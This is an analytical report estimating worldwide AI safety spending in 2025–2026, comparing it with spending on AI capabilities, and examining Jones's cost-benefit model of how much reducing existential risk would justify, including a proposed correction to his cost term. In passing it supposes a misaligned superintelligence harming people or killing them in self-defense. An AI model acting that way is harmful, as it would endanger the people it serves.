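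A 2016 Chinese law places charity work under the leadership of the Communist Party. Another 2016 law requires foreign nonprofits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, and public security authorities supervise them. Many Chinese nonprofits had received 80% to 90% of their money from abroad, but within a few years they were getting that share from Chinese sources. A foreign donor would therefore have trouble funding safety research in China at scale.

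AI safety work in China depends on the state, universities and companies. The largest institutions include the Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which both also work on capabilities. The Shanghai lab has a dedicated safety program and accounts for about a tenth of the papers in a database of Chinese research on frontier AI safety. China's counterpart to the Western safety institutes began in 2025 as a network of people employed elsewhere, with no budget of its own. Some companies sell safety as a service.

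China may still spend money on safety despite the lack of philanthropy. A Chinese lab, like an American one, may pay for developing a model and testing it from the same budget, and outsiders can't separate the two. Chinese state and company spending should therefore appear in a total as unknown, because a zero would suggest that somebody had measured it.

### Investors

Venture capital raised is not annual spending. An investor buys part of a company, and the company puts the money in the bank to pay for several years of work. A rough conversion is:

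annual spending = money raised ÷ number of years it will last

Goodfire, the interpretability start-up, raised $150 million in early 2026, but counting all of it as safety spending that year would be wrong. McAleese estimated that the company had 29 full-time-equivalent staff in September 2025. If each cost $500,000 a year including computing, Goodfire would spend $14.5 million a year, and the $150 million would last about ten years. Goodfire probably plans to grow and spend the money much faster than that, but not all within 2026.

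The problem is much larger with Safe Superintelligence. Singh, citing *The Economist*, reports that the company raised $1 billion within four months of its founding in June 2024 and that a later $5 billion from Nvidia brought its total to $8 billion. Classifying it as a safety organization would add more than twice the $3.5 billion in AI safety grants from all years that Manifund's database contained by November 2026. No total should include the company's reported $32 billion valuation, which is an estimate of what the whole company is worth.

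According to the same article, 29 new AI research companies raised $23 billion over two years. Several describe safety or human control as part of their purpose, so counting their funding on that basis could add billions more to the total.

Market reports offer a narrower count of start-ups. New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* lists 54 investment rounds:

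| Period | Money raised | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $369 million | 20 |
| 2025 | $626 million | 25 |
| January to May 2026 | $439 million | 9 |

The 2024 total is smaller than the $1 billion Safe Superintelligence had raised by that autumn, so the firm must have left Safe Superintelligence out. It included LMArena, which raised $150 million in 2026 and is best known for ranking chatbots by asking people which answers they prefer. *Safetywashing* found that a benchmark of preferred answers correlated closely with general capabilities. Removing LMArena alone would lower the 2026 total by about a third.

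New Market Pitch also sells a report on this market, which gives it a reason to define the market broadly and emphasize growth. Its list is useful for finding companies, but anyone using it for an estimate should confirm each round in an announcement from the company or its investors and check what the company does. The rest of the calculation assumes that companies spend each round evenly over three years, starting in the year they raise it. The full list then gives spending of $330 million in 2025 and $480 million in 2026, and the low case counts half of each.

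### The combined total

The table below is an illustration, not a published estimate. It converts pounds to dollars at an assumed rate of $1.33 and uses UK financial years starting in 2025 and 2026. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Source | 2025 | 2026 | What it counts | Confidence | Risk of double counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | 510–570 | 610–1,850 | Manifund's list of funders, mostly commitments and plans | Medium for 2025, low for 2026 | Low to medium |
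| UK AISI | 90 | 80 | Planned budget | High | Low, if its grants are not added |
| US CAISI | 10 | 10 | Appropriation for fiscal 2026, assumed to be the same in 2025 | Medium | Low |
| Universities | 20–150 | 30–240 | Assumed cost of papers with no visible link to the safety field | Low | Medium |
| Four frontier companies | 150–1,900 | 600–5,600 | Staff and computing power for safety | Very low | Medium |
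| Safety start-ups | 170–330 | 240–480 | Market report, spread over three years | Low | Medium |
| Safe Superintelligence | 300–750 | 800–2,000 | All its reported funding, spread over four to ten years | Very low | Low |

The low philanthropic figure for 2025 uses Coefficient Giving's total for its AI grants instead of Manifund's. The low figure for 2026 includes only grants and recommendations that funders have disclosed. Companies' internal spending for 2026 comes from the earlier calculation for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The 2025 range is the low result divided by four and the high result divided by three. Computing makes up most of the cost, and Epoch AI estimates that spending on it has grown about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

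The Safe Superintelligence row is based on the assumption that Nvidia's $5 billion arrived in 2026, which leaves $3 billion for the 2025 calculation. The row covers all of the company's work, so a reader who considers that work mostly capabilities research would exclude most or all of the amount.

These sums give four possible totals:

| What the total includes | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy, government and universities | $0.6–0.8 billion | $0.7–2.2 billion |
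| The same, with companies' internal spending | $0.8–2.7 billion | $1.3–7.8 billion |
| The same as the first row, with investor money | $1.1–1.9 billion | $1.8–4.7 billion |
| Everything | $1.3–3.8 billion | $2.4–10.3 billion |

The first row is the most useful for a donor who wants to know how much money is available outside companies, but it still mixes commitments with annual budgets. If Coefficient's recipients spend their grants evenly over three years, the top of its 2026 range would fall by about $0.5 billion. ChinaTalk estimates Western safety philanthropy at $250 million to $600 million a year, which is entirely below the philanthropic range for 2026, but it expects giving to go well beyond $1 billion by 2027.

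Some money could appear in more than one row. For example, when a frontier company pays a start-up to test a model, the payment is part of the company's safety costs and also helps fund the start-up's work. A philanthropic investment in a start-up could appear under both philanthropy and investor money.

Companies' internal spending accounts for most of the uncertainty in the 2026 total. Its range is $5 billion wide, about 63% of the width of the full total's range. Philanthropy contributes about 16% of that range and Safe Superintelligence about 15%. Government budgets matter little by comparison. Adding $100 million for the European and Canadian institutes together would raise the lowest 2026 total in the first row by about 14%, but the highest total with everything included by only 1%.

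## Comparing safety with capabilities

A safety-to-capabilities ratio divides one uncertain number by another. If the safety estimate could be off by a factor of two in either direction, and the capabilities estimate by a factor of three, the ratio could be off by a factor of six. Estimators can avoid some errors by using the same unit, year and scope for both numbers.

When calculating the share of a company's staff who work on safety, it is easy to overlook that the two headcounts may come from different dates. Glass.ai found 119 safety staff at Anthropic in March 2026, and Zvi puts the company's total headcount at about 5,300 at the end of September. Dividing the first number by the second gives 2.2%, but Anthropic probably hired many people in those six months, including some for safety, so this share may be wrong for both dates.

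A share of the total also differs from a ratio to everything else. If safety makes up 20% of the work, the ratio of safety to other work is 1 to 4. When both numbers come from the same total, the ratios below compare safety with the rest of that total.

### Choosing a figure for capabilities

Companies don't publish a figure for capabilities work alone, so estimators have to use substitutes. The most common substitutes all include other kinds of work.

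| Substitute for capabilities work | Size | What else it includes or leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure at Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta | About $725 billion planned for 2026 | Includes data centers that serve customers |
| Research and development (R&D) at OpenAI | $19.2 billion in 2025 | Includes safety research, leaves out other companies |
| All employees at four frontier companies | More than 11,000 in March 2026 | Includes sales, legal and safety staff |
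| Capabilities researchers worldwide | Perhaps 100,000 in 2023 | A guess that may include most of machine learning |
| Papers at ICLR and ICML | 11,979 in 2026 | Includes work on ethics and reliability, leaves out unpublished company research |

Someone choosing a career would learn most from comparing the number of safety researchers with the number of capabilities researchers. A donor needs to compare spending, preferably the research budgets for safety and capabilities.

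### People and papers

According to Mint, Glass.ai counted 373 safety staff among the more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4%. That is roughly one safety worker for every 28 other employees, but many of those employees sell products, draft contracts or run offices. If half of the 28 worked on making models more capable, which is only an assumption, there would be one safety worker for every 14 people doing that work.

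A narrower definition of safety lowers the ratio. McAleese counted 105 safety FTEs at the same companies in September 2025, or about 1 to 100 against the 11,000 employees. The dates are six months apart, but most of the difference from 1 to 28 comes from the definition of safety staff.

Safety's share is higher when measured by papers. The conference tracker classed 999 of the 11,979 papers at ICLR and ICML in 2026 as safety, which is 8.3%, or one safety paper for every 11 others. Some of those others are about fairness or reliability, so there are fewer than 11 capabilities papers for each safety paper. This ratio is a poor measure of effort inside companies, which keep much of their capabilities research private.

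ETO estimates that safety made up 2% of AI research from 2018 to 2023, a ratio of 1 to 49 between safety and other research. However, much of that other research is applied work that doesn't make the most advanced general models more capable.

### Comparing grants with data centers

The most extreme ratios compare safety grants with the cost of data centers. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital expenditure for 2026, according to figures the Financial Times compiled after the companies' first-quarter results. Manifund expects philanthropic funders to give about $1.85 billion to AI safety in the same year, so the ratio is about 1 to 390. The ratio is about 1 to 1,200 when counting only the $607 million that funders have disclosed in enough detail to check.

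Both ratios make safety look smaller than it is, partly because much of the new computing capacity will never be used to develop frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, including what it needed to serve customers. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably used less than half.

The comparison also includes corporate money on the capabilities side but not on the safety side. By the earlier illustrative estimate, companies' internal safety spending could be between $0.6 billion and $5.6 billion in 2026. Adding the high figure to Manifund's $1.85 billion would change the ratio from 1:390 to about 1:100.

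Finally, data centers and chips last for several years. If they lasted five years on average, the cost per year would be a fifth of the $725 billion, or $145 billion, and the original ratio would be 1 to 78 even without counting any company safety spending.

### A fairer comparison of money

R&D spending at frontier companies is a better comparison for safety spending because it covers the people and computing that go into new models. TechSpot reports that OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on R&D in 2025, including $10.59 billion that went to Microsoft. The Microsoft payments were probably mostly for computing.

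Epoch AI used press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D computing in 2025 and $2.7 billion on computing for customers, out of $9.7 billion in total expenses. The company's later prospectus, as reported in Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*, allows a partial check. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure, only 8% more than Epoch AI's two computing figures combined, but its operating expenses were $12.65 billion, 30% more than Epoch AI's total. Most of the gap in total expenses was in pay and other costs, so the $4.1 billion leaves out a substantial part of what Anthropic spent on research.

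The cost of training released models greatly understates total capabilities spending. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D computing in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data, basic research and unreleased models. Final runs accounted for 23% of R&D computing spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies.

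Denain and Wu took the Chinese companies' R&D computing costs from their stock market filings, but had to estimate the cost of each final run:

training cost = (calculations needed ÷ calculations a chip completes per hour) × price per chip-hour

Chips run well below their top speed. For most training, Denain and Wu assumed that chips reach 15% to 35% of it and cost $1.50 to $3.00 each per hour. The most expensive combination of these assumptions gives a cost almost five times as high as the cheapest.

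The choice between counting only final training runs and counting all R&D computing matters even more. McAleese estimates that philanthropic safety funding in 2024 was a little over $100 million. That is about one-fifth of what OpenAI spent on final training runs and about one-fiftieth of what it spent on all R&D computing.

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its R&D computing during one week in July 2026, or about one unit for every 16 used on other R&D. This is the best-matched comparison because both figures use the same unit and cover the same company and week. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026, or 66% of the company's computing costs. If the 6% held for all six months, safety used about $356 million of computing, or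 4% of the company's total.

The 66% is higher than the 25% to 60% assumed in the earlier estimate of Anthropic's safety costs. Using 66% would raise the low estimate from $182 million a year to about $400 million, but the high estimate only from $1.8 billion to $1.9 billion.

A ratio for the wider field requires more guesswork. The illustration below adds OpenAI's $19.2 billion for 2025 to Anthropic's $4.1 billion and assumes that Google DeepMind and xAI together spent as much as those two combined. For safety spending, it uses the earlier totals for philanthropy, governments, universities and companies' internal work. It subtracts the internal work from the capabilities side because companies' R&D spending probably includes it.

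| 2025 | High safety estimate | Low safety estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Safety spending | $2.7 billion | $0.8 billion |
| R&D at the four companies | $46.6 billion | $46.6 billion |
| Internal safety spending to subtract | $1.9 billion | $0.15 billion |
| Capabilities spending | $44.7 billion | $46.4 billion |
| **Ratio** | **1 to 17** | **1 to 58** |

If Google DeepMind and xAI spent half as much as assumed, the ratios would be 1 to 12 and 1 to 43. Using the higher research share for Anthropic would change the ratio of 1 to 58 to about 1 to 50. The calculation leaves out Meta, most Chinese companies and university research on capabilities. Including any of them would make safety's share smaller.

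Comparing grants with data centers gives a much larger gap than even the 1 to 58. For 2025, Manifund's $566 million and the four technology companies' $410 billion of capital expenditure give a ratio of about 1 to 720.

### Where the well-known ratios come from

In March 2023, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (Aschenbrenner, 2023) estimated that there were plausibly 100,000 researchers working on machine-learning capabilities and 300 on alignment, a widely repeated ratio of about 300 to 1. Aschenbrenner was trying to correct the impression, which he had once shared, that the problem already had plenty of people and money.

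The figure of 300 matches McAleese's count of technical safety FTEs for 2022. The figure of 100,000 is much less certain. Aschenbrenner supported it by saying that 30,000 people had attended ICML, but attendees may include students, recruiters and biologists who use machine learning to study proteins. His ratio therefore compares a narrow group of safety researchers with a much broader group. If only 10,000 of the 100,000 were trying to make general AI systems more capable, the ratio would be about 33 to 1.

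People have drawn different conclusions from the same numbers. One forum commenter took them as a reason for hope, because they suggested that humanity had not yet tried to solve alignment.

Two other commonly claimed ratios, 1 to 1,000 and 1 to 10,000, are harder to trace, but it is useful to check what each would imply. Compared with the $410 billion of capital expenditure in 2025, a ratio of 1 to 1,000 implies $410 million for safety, almost exactly the amount Manifund attributes to Coefficient Giving alone. A ratio of 1 to 10,000 implies $41 million, less than half the budget of the UK's AI Security Institute. If that ratio referred to people, McAleese's 1,100 safety FTEs would imply 11 million capabilities workers.

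Some ratios don't match the figures published beside them. One reference website gave a ratio of 10,000 to 1 alongside estimates of $100 billion for capabilities and $250 million to $400 million for safety. Those amounts give a ratio between 250 to 1 and 400 to 1, so the published ratio was 25 to 40 times too high. Readers can catch this kind of mistake by dividing the two amounts, but only if the source gives both.

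### Whether the ratio is rising or falling

Published papers suggest that safety is catching up. The conference tracker lists one safety paper for about every 65 others in 2023, 15 in 2025 and 11 in 2026.

The evidence on staff is weaker and suggests the opposite, that the capabilities field is growing faster than safety. Technical safety work has probably grown by 20% to 30% a year, while a commenter on McAleese's 2025 count estimated that capabilities was growing by about 30% to 40%. The commenter cited a claim that OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000, that Anthropic and DeepMind had more than tripled, and that the number of machine-learning papers doubled roughly every two years.

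If the staff increases took four years, OpenAI grew by 78% a year and a company that tripled in size grew by 32% a year. Doubling every two years means growing by 41% a year. The commenter's range therefore fits the papers and the slower-growing companies, but not OpenAI. None of these figures directly measures the number of capabilities researchers, since companies also hired people to sell and support their products.

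If safety staff grew by 25% a year and capabilities staff by 35%, a ratio of 1 to 28 would become 1 to 35 in three years. If both grew by 30%, which is within both ranges, the ratio wouldn't change. At 35% annual growth, Aschenbrenner's 100,000 researchers would have become about 210,000 by September 2025. McAleese counted 604 technical safety FTEs that month, so the ratio would be about 1 to 350, close to where it started even though the safety count had doubled.

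Capabilities spending has grown faster still. By TechSpot's figures, OpenAI's R&D spending rose 146%, from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025. Over the same period, giving by the four philanthropic funders with comparable figures rose 83%, from $244 million to $447 million. OpenAI's R&D spending was therefore 32 times those funders' giving in 2024 and 43 times in 2025.

The gap may have widened again in 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic spent almost five times as much on training, research and internal use in the first half of the year as in the first half of 2025. Manifund's expected philanthropic total for 2026 is only 3.3 times its total for 2025, and much of that increase is still only planned.

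Comparing the same philanthropic totals with capital expenditure makes the trend look better. The ratio improves from 1:720 in 2025 to 1:390 in 2026, because the four technology companies planned to raise their capital expenditure by only 77%. With only the disclosed grants for 2026, the ratio instead worsens to 1:1,200, although funders will probably disclose more.

Companies' internal safety spending could change the overall trend, but no comparable figures exist for any two years. If safety's share of Anthropic's research computing had stayed the same, the company's spending on safety computing would have grown almost fivefold, as its total spending on research computing did.

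### Why papers and money disagree

Paper counts ignore how much each paper cost, so safety research can gain on capabilities research in papers while falling behind in spending. Suppose researchers publish 10 safety papers at $200,000 each and 200 capabilities papers at $1 million each. The next year they publish 20 safety papers at the same cost and 240 capabilities papers at $3 million each. The ratio of safety to capabilities papers rises from 1:20 to 1:12, while the ratio of spending falls from 1:100 to 1:180.

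Rising computing costs can have this effect because they make up so much of capabilities spending. In the parts of 2025 covered by Epoch AI's breakdown, MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D computing and $48 million on staff, while Z.ai spent $183 million on R&D computing and $72 million on staff. A company can greatly increase its capabilities effort by buying more chips, without hiring many people or publishing more papers.

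Academics can also move into safety without new grants, which adds to the number of safety papers but not to the funding that Manifund tracks. When companies stop publishing their capabilities research, safety's share of papers rises even if nobody changes jobs.

### Different needs for people and computing

Nobody has shown that safety needs as much labor and computing as capabilities, so a ratio of 1 to 50 doesn't mean that safety has a fiftieth of the resources it needs.

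Safety research may need less money partly because it can use models already paid for by capabilities budgets. A team studying deception in a finished model pays for its experiments but not for the model's training. Competing companies may also pay separately to discover the same way of making models more capable, while they can all use a published safety method. Denain and Wu looked for signs that companies behind the frontier save on experiments by learning from the leaders. MiniMax's spending fitted this idea but Z.ai's did not, so it is unclear how much of the leaders' spending other companies avoid repeating.

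Small teams can also achieve a great deal. According to Mint, a core team of about a dozen people at DeepMind, a company of about 4,000, did most of its Nobel Prize-winning work on protein folding. The same column complains that one person wrote most of the 84-page set of moral guidelines for Anthropic's Claude models. That may be too few people for such an important document, but the number of authors alone doesn't show whether more would have improved it.

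Safety could also need more resources than capabilities in some areas. A company can release a model that fails at some tasks, but a safeguard against biological weapons may have to work almost every time. Developers have to test each new model and monitor it in use, so the costs of testing and monitoring rise with the number of models and users. OpenAI's safety monitoring, for example, adds about 20% to its computing needs.

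The right balance between safety and capabilities may therefore differ for people and computing. A theoretical project might need ten more researchers and hardly any chips, while a test of safeguards on a frontier model might need many chips and hardly any more researchers. A proposal to reserve a fixed share for safety would have to specify which resource it covers and how the total is defined. At Anthropic, 6% of research computing is about 4% of all computing, and neither figure shows what share of the staff should work on safety.

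## Calculating how much the risk would justify spending

Economists can estimate how much to spend on safety without comparing it with spending on capabilities. They first ask how much people would pay to lower their risk of dying by a given amount, then how far safety spending could reduce the risk from AI.

Jones (2025) applied this method to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* and found that spending at least 1% of GDP a year was worthwhile in most of the cases he simulated. For the United States, that is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026). This is about 30 times the highest illustrative total for worldwide safety spending in 2026 by donors, governments, universities, companies and investors. However, Jones's equations appear to leave out most of the cost. Correcting them reduces the justified spending in his central case from 15.8%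 of GDP to zero.

### The value of a statistical life

Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their own risk of death by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call this $10 million the value of a statistical life. It is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in risk, not the cost of saving a life, which may be much lower or higher.

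US government agencies use a value of about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The basic calculation is:

willingness to pay = reduction in risk × value of a statistical life

Lowering one person's risk by one percentage point is therefore worth 0.01 × $10 million = $100,000. That is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000), but people could spread the payment over many years. If the risk were 20 years away, they could pay $5,000 a year, or about 6% of GDP per person. This is the most they should pay to remove the whole risk, and the limit would be half as high if spending could remove only half of it.

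The calculation excludes benefits to future generations. Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes. They think democratic governments could not adopt a policy based on the interests of all future people, because it could require extreme sacrifices from people alive now.

### The comparison with Covid-19

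Covid-19 had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back economic activity to avoid it. Jones reasons that if AI poses at least as large a risk, giving up a similar share of GDP could be worthwhile. He acknowledges that the pandemic was short and that 4% may not have been the right amount. In earlier work with two colleagues, he calculated that society would give up 28% of GDP to avoid a Covid-19 mortality rate of 0.44%.

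The economist Danial Lashkari questioned the analogy with Covid-19 in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, which he presented at a conference. He noted that Covid-19 caused identifiable deaths and that the costs of fighting it were clear, while both are more speculative for AI. He suggested climate change as another comparison. The United States spends about 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP on limiting climate change.

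### Jones's model

The model represents the population as one typical person with income y. This person spends x on reducing the risk from AI and consumes the rest, c = y − x. After a period of about ten years, everyone dies with probability δ(x), which falls as spending rises. The person chooses x to maximize:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u(c) is the utility, or satisfaction, from consumption during the period. V is the utility of the rest of the person's life, and β makes later utility count slightly less than present utility. The best amount of spending satisfies this condition:

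u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

The left side is the enjoyment lost by consuming one dollar less now. The right side is the expected future utility gained by spending that dollar on safety. The person should keep spending until the two are equal.

Jones rearranges the condition into a form that is easier to estimate:

s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × v

The share of income spent on safety is s, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The remaining risk is δ, and v is the value of the rest of a person's life, measured in years of consumption. If that value is $10 million and average annual consumption is $56,000, v is about 180. If η is 0.01 and δ is 1%, s is about 1.8% (0.01 × 0.01 × 180).

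For a fuller calculation, the model needs a curve showing how spending reduces the risk:

δ(x) = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−αNx)

The risk without any spending is δ₀, and φ is the share of it that spending could ever remove. The last term shrinks as N people each spend more, but each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. The value of α sets how well spending works. Jones derives it from ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that the whole of one year's GDP would eliminate. These are the central values and the ranges he used in the simulations:

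| Input | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction without spending (δ₀) | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Share of the risk that spending can remove (φ) | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate (ξ) | 50% | 0% to 99% |
| Value of the rest of a person's life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the risk arrives (T) | 10 | 5 to 20 |

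### Working the central case

A typical 40-year-old American has about 40 years left to live, but will have only 30 when the risk arrives in ten years. The value of their remaining life therefore falls from 180 years of consumption to 135, or to about 122 after discounting by 1% a year.

Jones also assumes that the utility of an extra dollar falls with the square of consumption, so each further sacrifice hurts more. Putting the central values into his condition gives:

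e^(6.93s) = 4.23 × (1 − s)²

The 6.93 is ten years multiplied by the natural logarithm of 2, because one year's GDP would halve the removable risk. The 4.23 is 6.93 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 122. As s rises, the left side grows and the right side shrinks. Both sides equal about 3.0 when s is 15.8%, so the typical person should spend 15.8% of income on safety. That would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

When s is zero, the left side is 1 and the right side is 4.23. If the right side were below 1 at that point, even the first dollar would cost more than it is worth, and the best amount to spend would be zero. This happens if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, which lowers the 4.23 to 0.42, or if spending a year's GDP would eliminate only 10% of the removable risk, which lowers it to 0.64.

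With the other inputs held at their central values, spending stops being worthwhile if the risk is below about 0.24%, the removable share is below about 12%, or ξ is below about 15%.

### The simulations

Jones ran the model 10 million times, drawing each uncertain input at random from its range. Justified spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs, zero in 33.1%, and between the two in fewer than 2%. DT Next therefore overstates the result in reporting that 1% was justified in "almost every scenario".

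When the risk could be as high as 10%, the average justified spending rose to 20.7% of GDP, and the share of runs in which no spending was justified fell to 12.8%.

These percentages depend on the ranges. The 65.1% is not the probability that large safety spending is worthwhile, because nobody has shown that every risk between 0% and 2% is equally likely.

### Concern for other people

The model can also include people who aren't born yet. Jones added one future generation as large as the present population and valued each life in it at twice an average American's remaining life. This raised the justified spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP in the central case, and from 8.1% to 18.4% on average across the simulations.

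A later extension by another author adds concern for people alive today. It divides income between consumption, foreign aid that saves lives, and AI safety. Aid budgets show that countries will give up some consumption to save strangers. The extension counts only the part of aid meant to save lives, because governments also give aid for diplomatic and commercial reasons. Preventing extinction would save about 8 billion people, and applying the same degree of concern to AI raises the simple estimate from 1.8% of GDP to about 4%.

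### An apparent error in the cost

The central case fails a simple check. Jones explains in slides from August 2025 that spending a year's GDP would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.75%. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, but a year's GDP is about $85,000 per person. Yet the model's optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, or more than a year and a half of GDP in total.

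The problem seems to be a mismatch in the units of time. The risk curve includes the effect of ten years of spending, while the cost side includes only one year of lost consumption. Counting the cost in all ten years divides the 4.23 by ten:

e^(6.93s) = 0.423 × (1 − s)²

The right side now starts below 1, so the best amount to spend is zero. The last column of the table applies the same change to other cases. It is a recalculation from the paper's equations, not a published correction.

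| Case | Share of GDP with the original equation | Share of GDP with the cost counted every year |
|---|---|---|
| Central case | 15.8% | 0% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 0% |
| Risk of 5% | 32.6% | 8.3% |
| One year's GDP eliminates 90% of the removable risk | 10.5% | 1.4% |
| One future generation included | 29.5% | 4.9% |

The paper doesn't include the cases with a 5% risk or 90% effectiveness, so both of their figures are new calculations.

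With the other central values unchanged, spending is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.4% or a year's GDP would eliminate more than about 81% of the removable risk. The simple estimate of 1.8% has the same problem and would fall to about 0.18% of GDP, or $56 billion a year for the United States. The share of simulations that justify spending 1% of GDP would probably be well below 65%, but finding the new figure would require rerunning them.

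A break-even calculation avoids the model's curve altogether:

reduction in risk needed = cost ÷ (population × value of a life)

The United States has 340 million people. If the years of life each would have left a decade from now are worth $7.5 million, spending $100 billion would pay for itself by lowering the risk by about 0.004 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.996%. In the model's central case, that spending would lower the risk by only about 0.001 percentage points. The case for it therefore depends on whether the first projects would work about four times as well as the curve implies.

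### Where the probability of extinction comes from

The 1% is an assumption. Jones calls it conservative because a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, by Katja Grace and colleagues, found a median estimate of 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If the cost is counted every year, assuming 5% instead of 1% raises the justified spending from zero to 8.3% of GDP.

Lashkari listed reasons to distrust the survey, including overconfidence and how the questions framed the risk. He quoted critics who thought its organizers had approached AI from the perspective of existential risk. Expertise in building AI also doesn't make someone good at forecasting extinction, for which there is no track record to learn from.

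*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without considering its incentives to help or harm them. In *i think we will be ok*, Gans makes the related argument that if people find such a system extremely valuable, they won't threaten its existence, so it won't need to kill them in self-defense. But this argument covers only one route to catastrophe, and Gans thinks the use of powerful AI by malicious people needs more attention.

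*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) calculates that even a 1% risk would justify giving up at least 10% of consumption every year. This assumes that AI would raise economic growth to 30% a year if catastrophe is avoided, and that the payment would remove the risk completely. The result is therefore an estimate of what complete safety would be worth, and doesn't show how much safety research could achieve.

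When nobody knows the right probability, one approach is to prepare for the worst plausible case, which Lashkari raised as a possible extension of the model. This wouldn't necessarily lead to more spending. A planner who assumed the highest plausible risk might spend heavily, but one who also assumed that safety work has no effect would spend nothing.

### What the spending would achieve

No study supports the assumption that spending a year's GDP would eliminate half the removable risk. The simulations use a range of 0% to 99%, which covers nearly every possibility and reflects how little anyone knows about the returns to safety spending.

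The shape of the curve, in which the first dollar does the most good and returns then decline smoothly, is also a guess. A few inexpensive discoveries might remove much of the risk, and modest spending would then easily pass the break-even test. Or research might achieve little until a difficult breakthrough, and the first billions would look wasted.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, presents a more recent model that focuses on this uncertainty. In this model, safety knowledge reduces the danger, but nobody knows in advance how productive safety research will be. Developers use the same computing power for safety research and for advancing AI, so more safety research leaves less for capabilities. Jones's model has no such trade-off because it takes the growth of income from AI as given.

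Jones's model also includes only one decision, while a real government could learn and adjust. Lashkari pointed out that people learn about the danger while they are deciding how quickly to adopt AI. A government could start with a smaller program and expand it if the research measurably reduced the risk. But waiting for evidence is risky if the danger arrives sooner than expected.

### A risk that everyone shares

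Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from small risks to individuals, such as car accidents. Applying that value to extinction assumes that losing humanity is exactly as bad as the sum of all the individual deaths. It could be worse, because extinction also prevents future lives. But Chevalier (2025) points out in *Existential AI risk* that the summed value may not match what societies have been willing to pay.

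Chevalier agrees that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk from AI, but compares the amounts with spending on asteroid defense. The United States has spent roughly $3 billion, by a generous estimate, on finding asteroids and learning to deflect them. Chevalier estimates that this lowered the risk of an asteroid destroying the country by 0.0012 percentage points over ten years. That is equivalent to saving about 4,000 lives at about $0.75 million each, a tenth of the $7.5 million in Jones's model.

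This estimate treats a city-destroying asteroid that hits the United States as if it would kill the whole population. Excluding these smaller asteroids raises the value to about $1.2 million per life, which is still far below $7.5 million.

People may spend little on preventing extinction even if they value it highly. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defense. The public may find it hard to judge how much to spend on very unlikely events. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) offers another explanation, that a higher risk of extinction makes people more impatient and therefore less willing to make long-term investments, including in preventing extinction.

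Countries may also rely on one another to pay. Jones calls the typical person in the model selfish because they value only their own life, but the model also assumes that people act together and each spend the same amount. Someone deciding alone would pay the full cost of their contribution and barely change the risk. Countries have a milder version of this problem, since American safety research would also protect people in countries that paid nothing. Chevalier warns that some countries might even speed up AI development while others slowed down.

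Another objection is that $10 million per life seems extravagant when some charities save lives for about $5,000 each. A commenter raised this on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* [orders of magnitude, or factors of ten] (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), a forum post about the paper. Impatient_Longtermist replied that the paper uses the standard values of government cost-benefit analysis and isn't meant to rank charities.

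The $10 million figure is the most a government should pay to save a life, while the $5,000 figure is what it costs those charities to save one. For AI safety to save lives as cheaply as the charities do, each $1 billion spent would have to lower the world's risk of extinction by about 0.0025 percentage points. For a US government that counted only American lives, at $7.5 million each, a reduction of 0.00004 percentage points would justify the same spending.

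### From worth paying to usefully spent

Even if society were willing to pay 1% of GDP, there may not be useful ways to spend it. Lashkari put all US investment in AI at about 1% of GDP in 2025, so a safety program of that size would have matched it. Estimating what a lower risk is worth doesn't show how quickly the field could expand.

Much of the cost might not be research spending. During the pandemic, most of the 4% was lost output, which required no new researchers. Jones says possible ways to reduce the risk are slowing AI down and concentrating on narrow uses such as medical research. The cost would then include the benefits people gave up by getting advanced AI later.

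Lashkari noted that most proposals for reducing the risk would affect AI development, which makes it hard to treat safety spending as a separate choice. Gans argues that sharply slowing AI is the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence, and that this won't happen because AI is too valuable. He dismisses existing safety research rather quickly, but he is right that being willing to pay doesn't make companies slow down.

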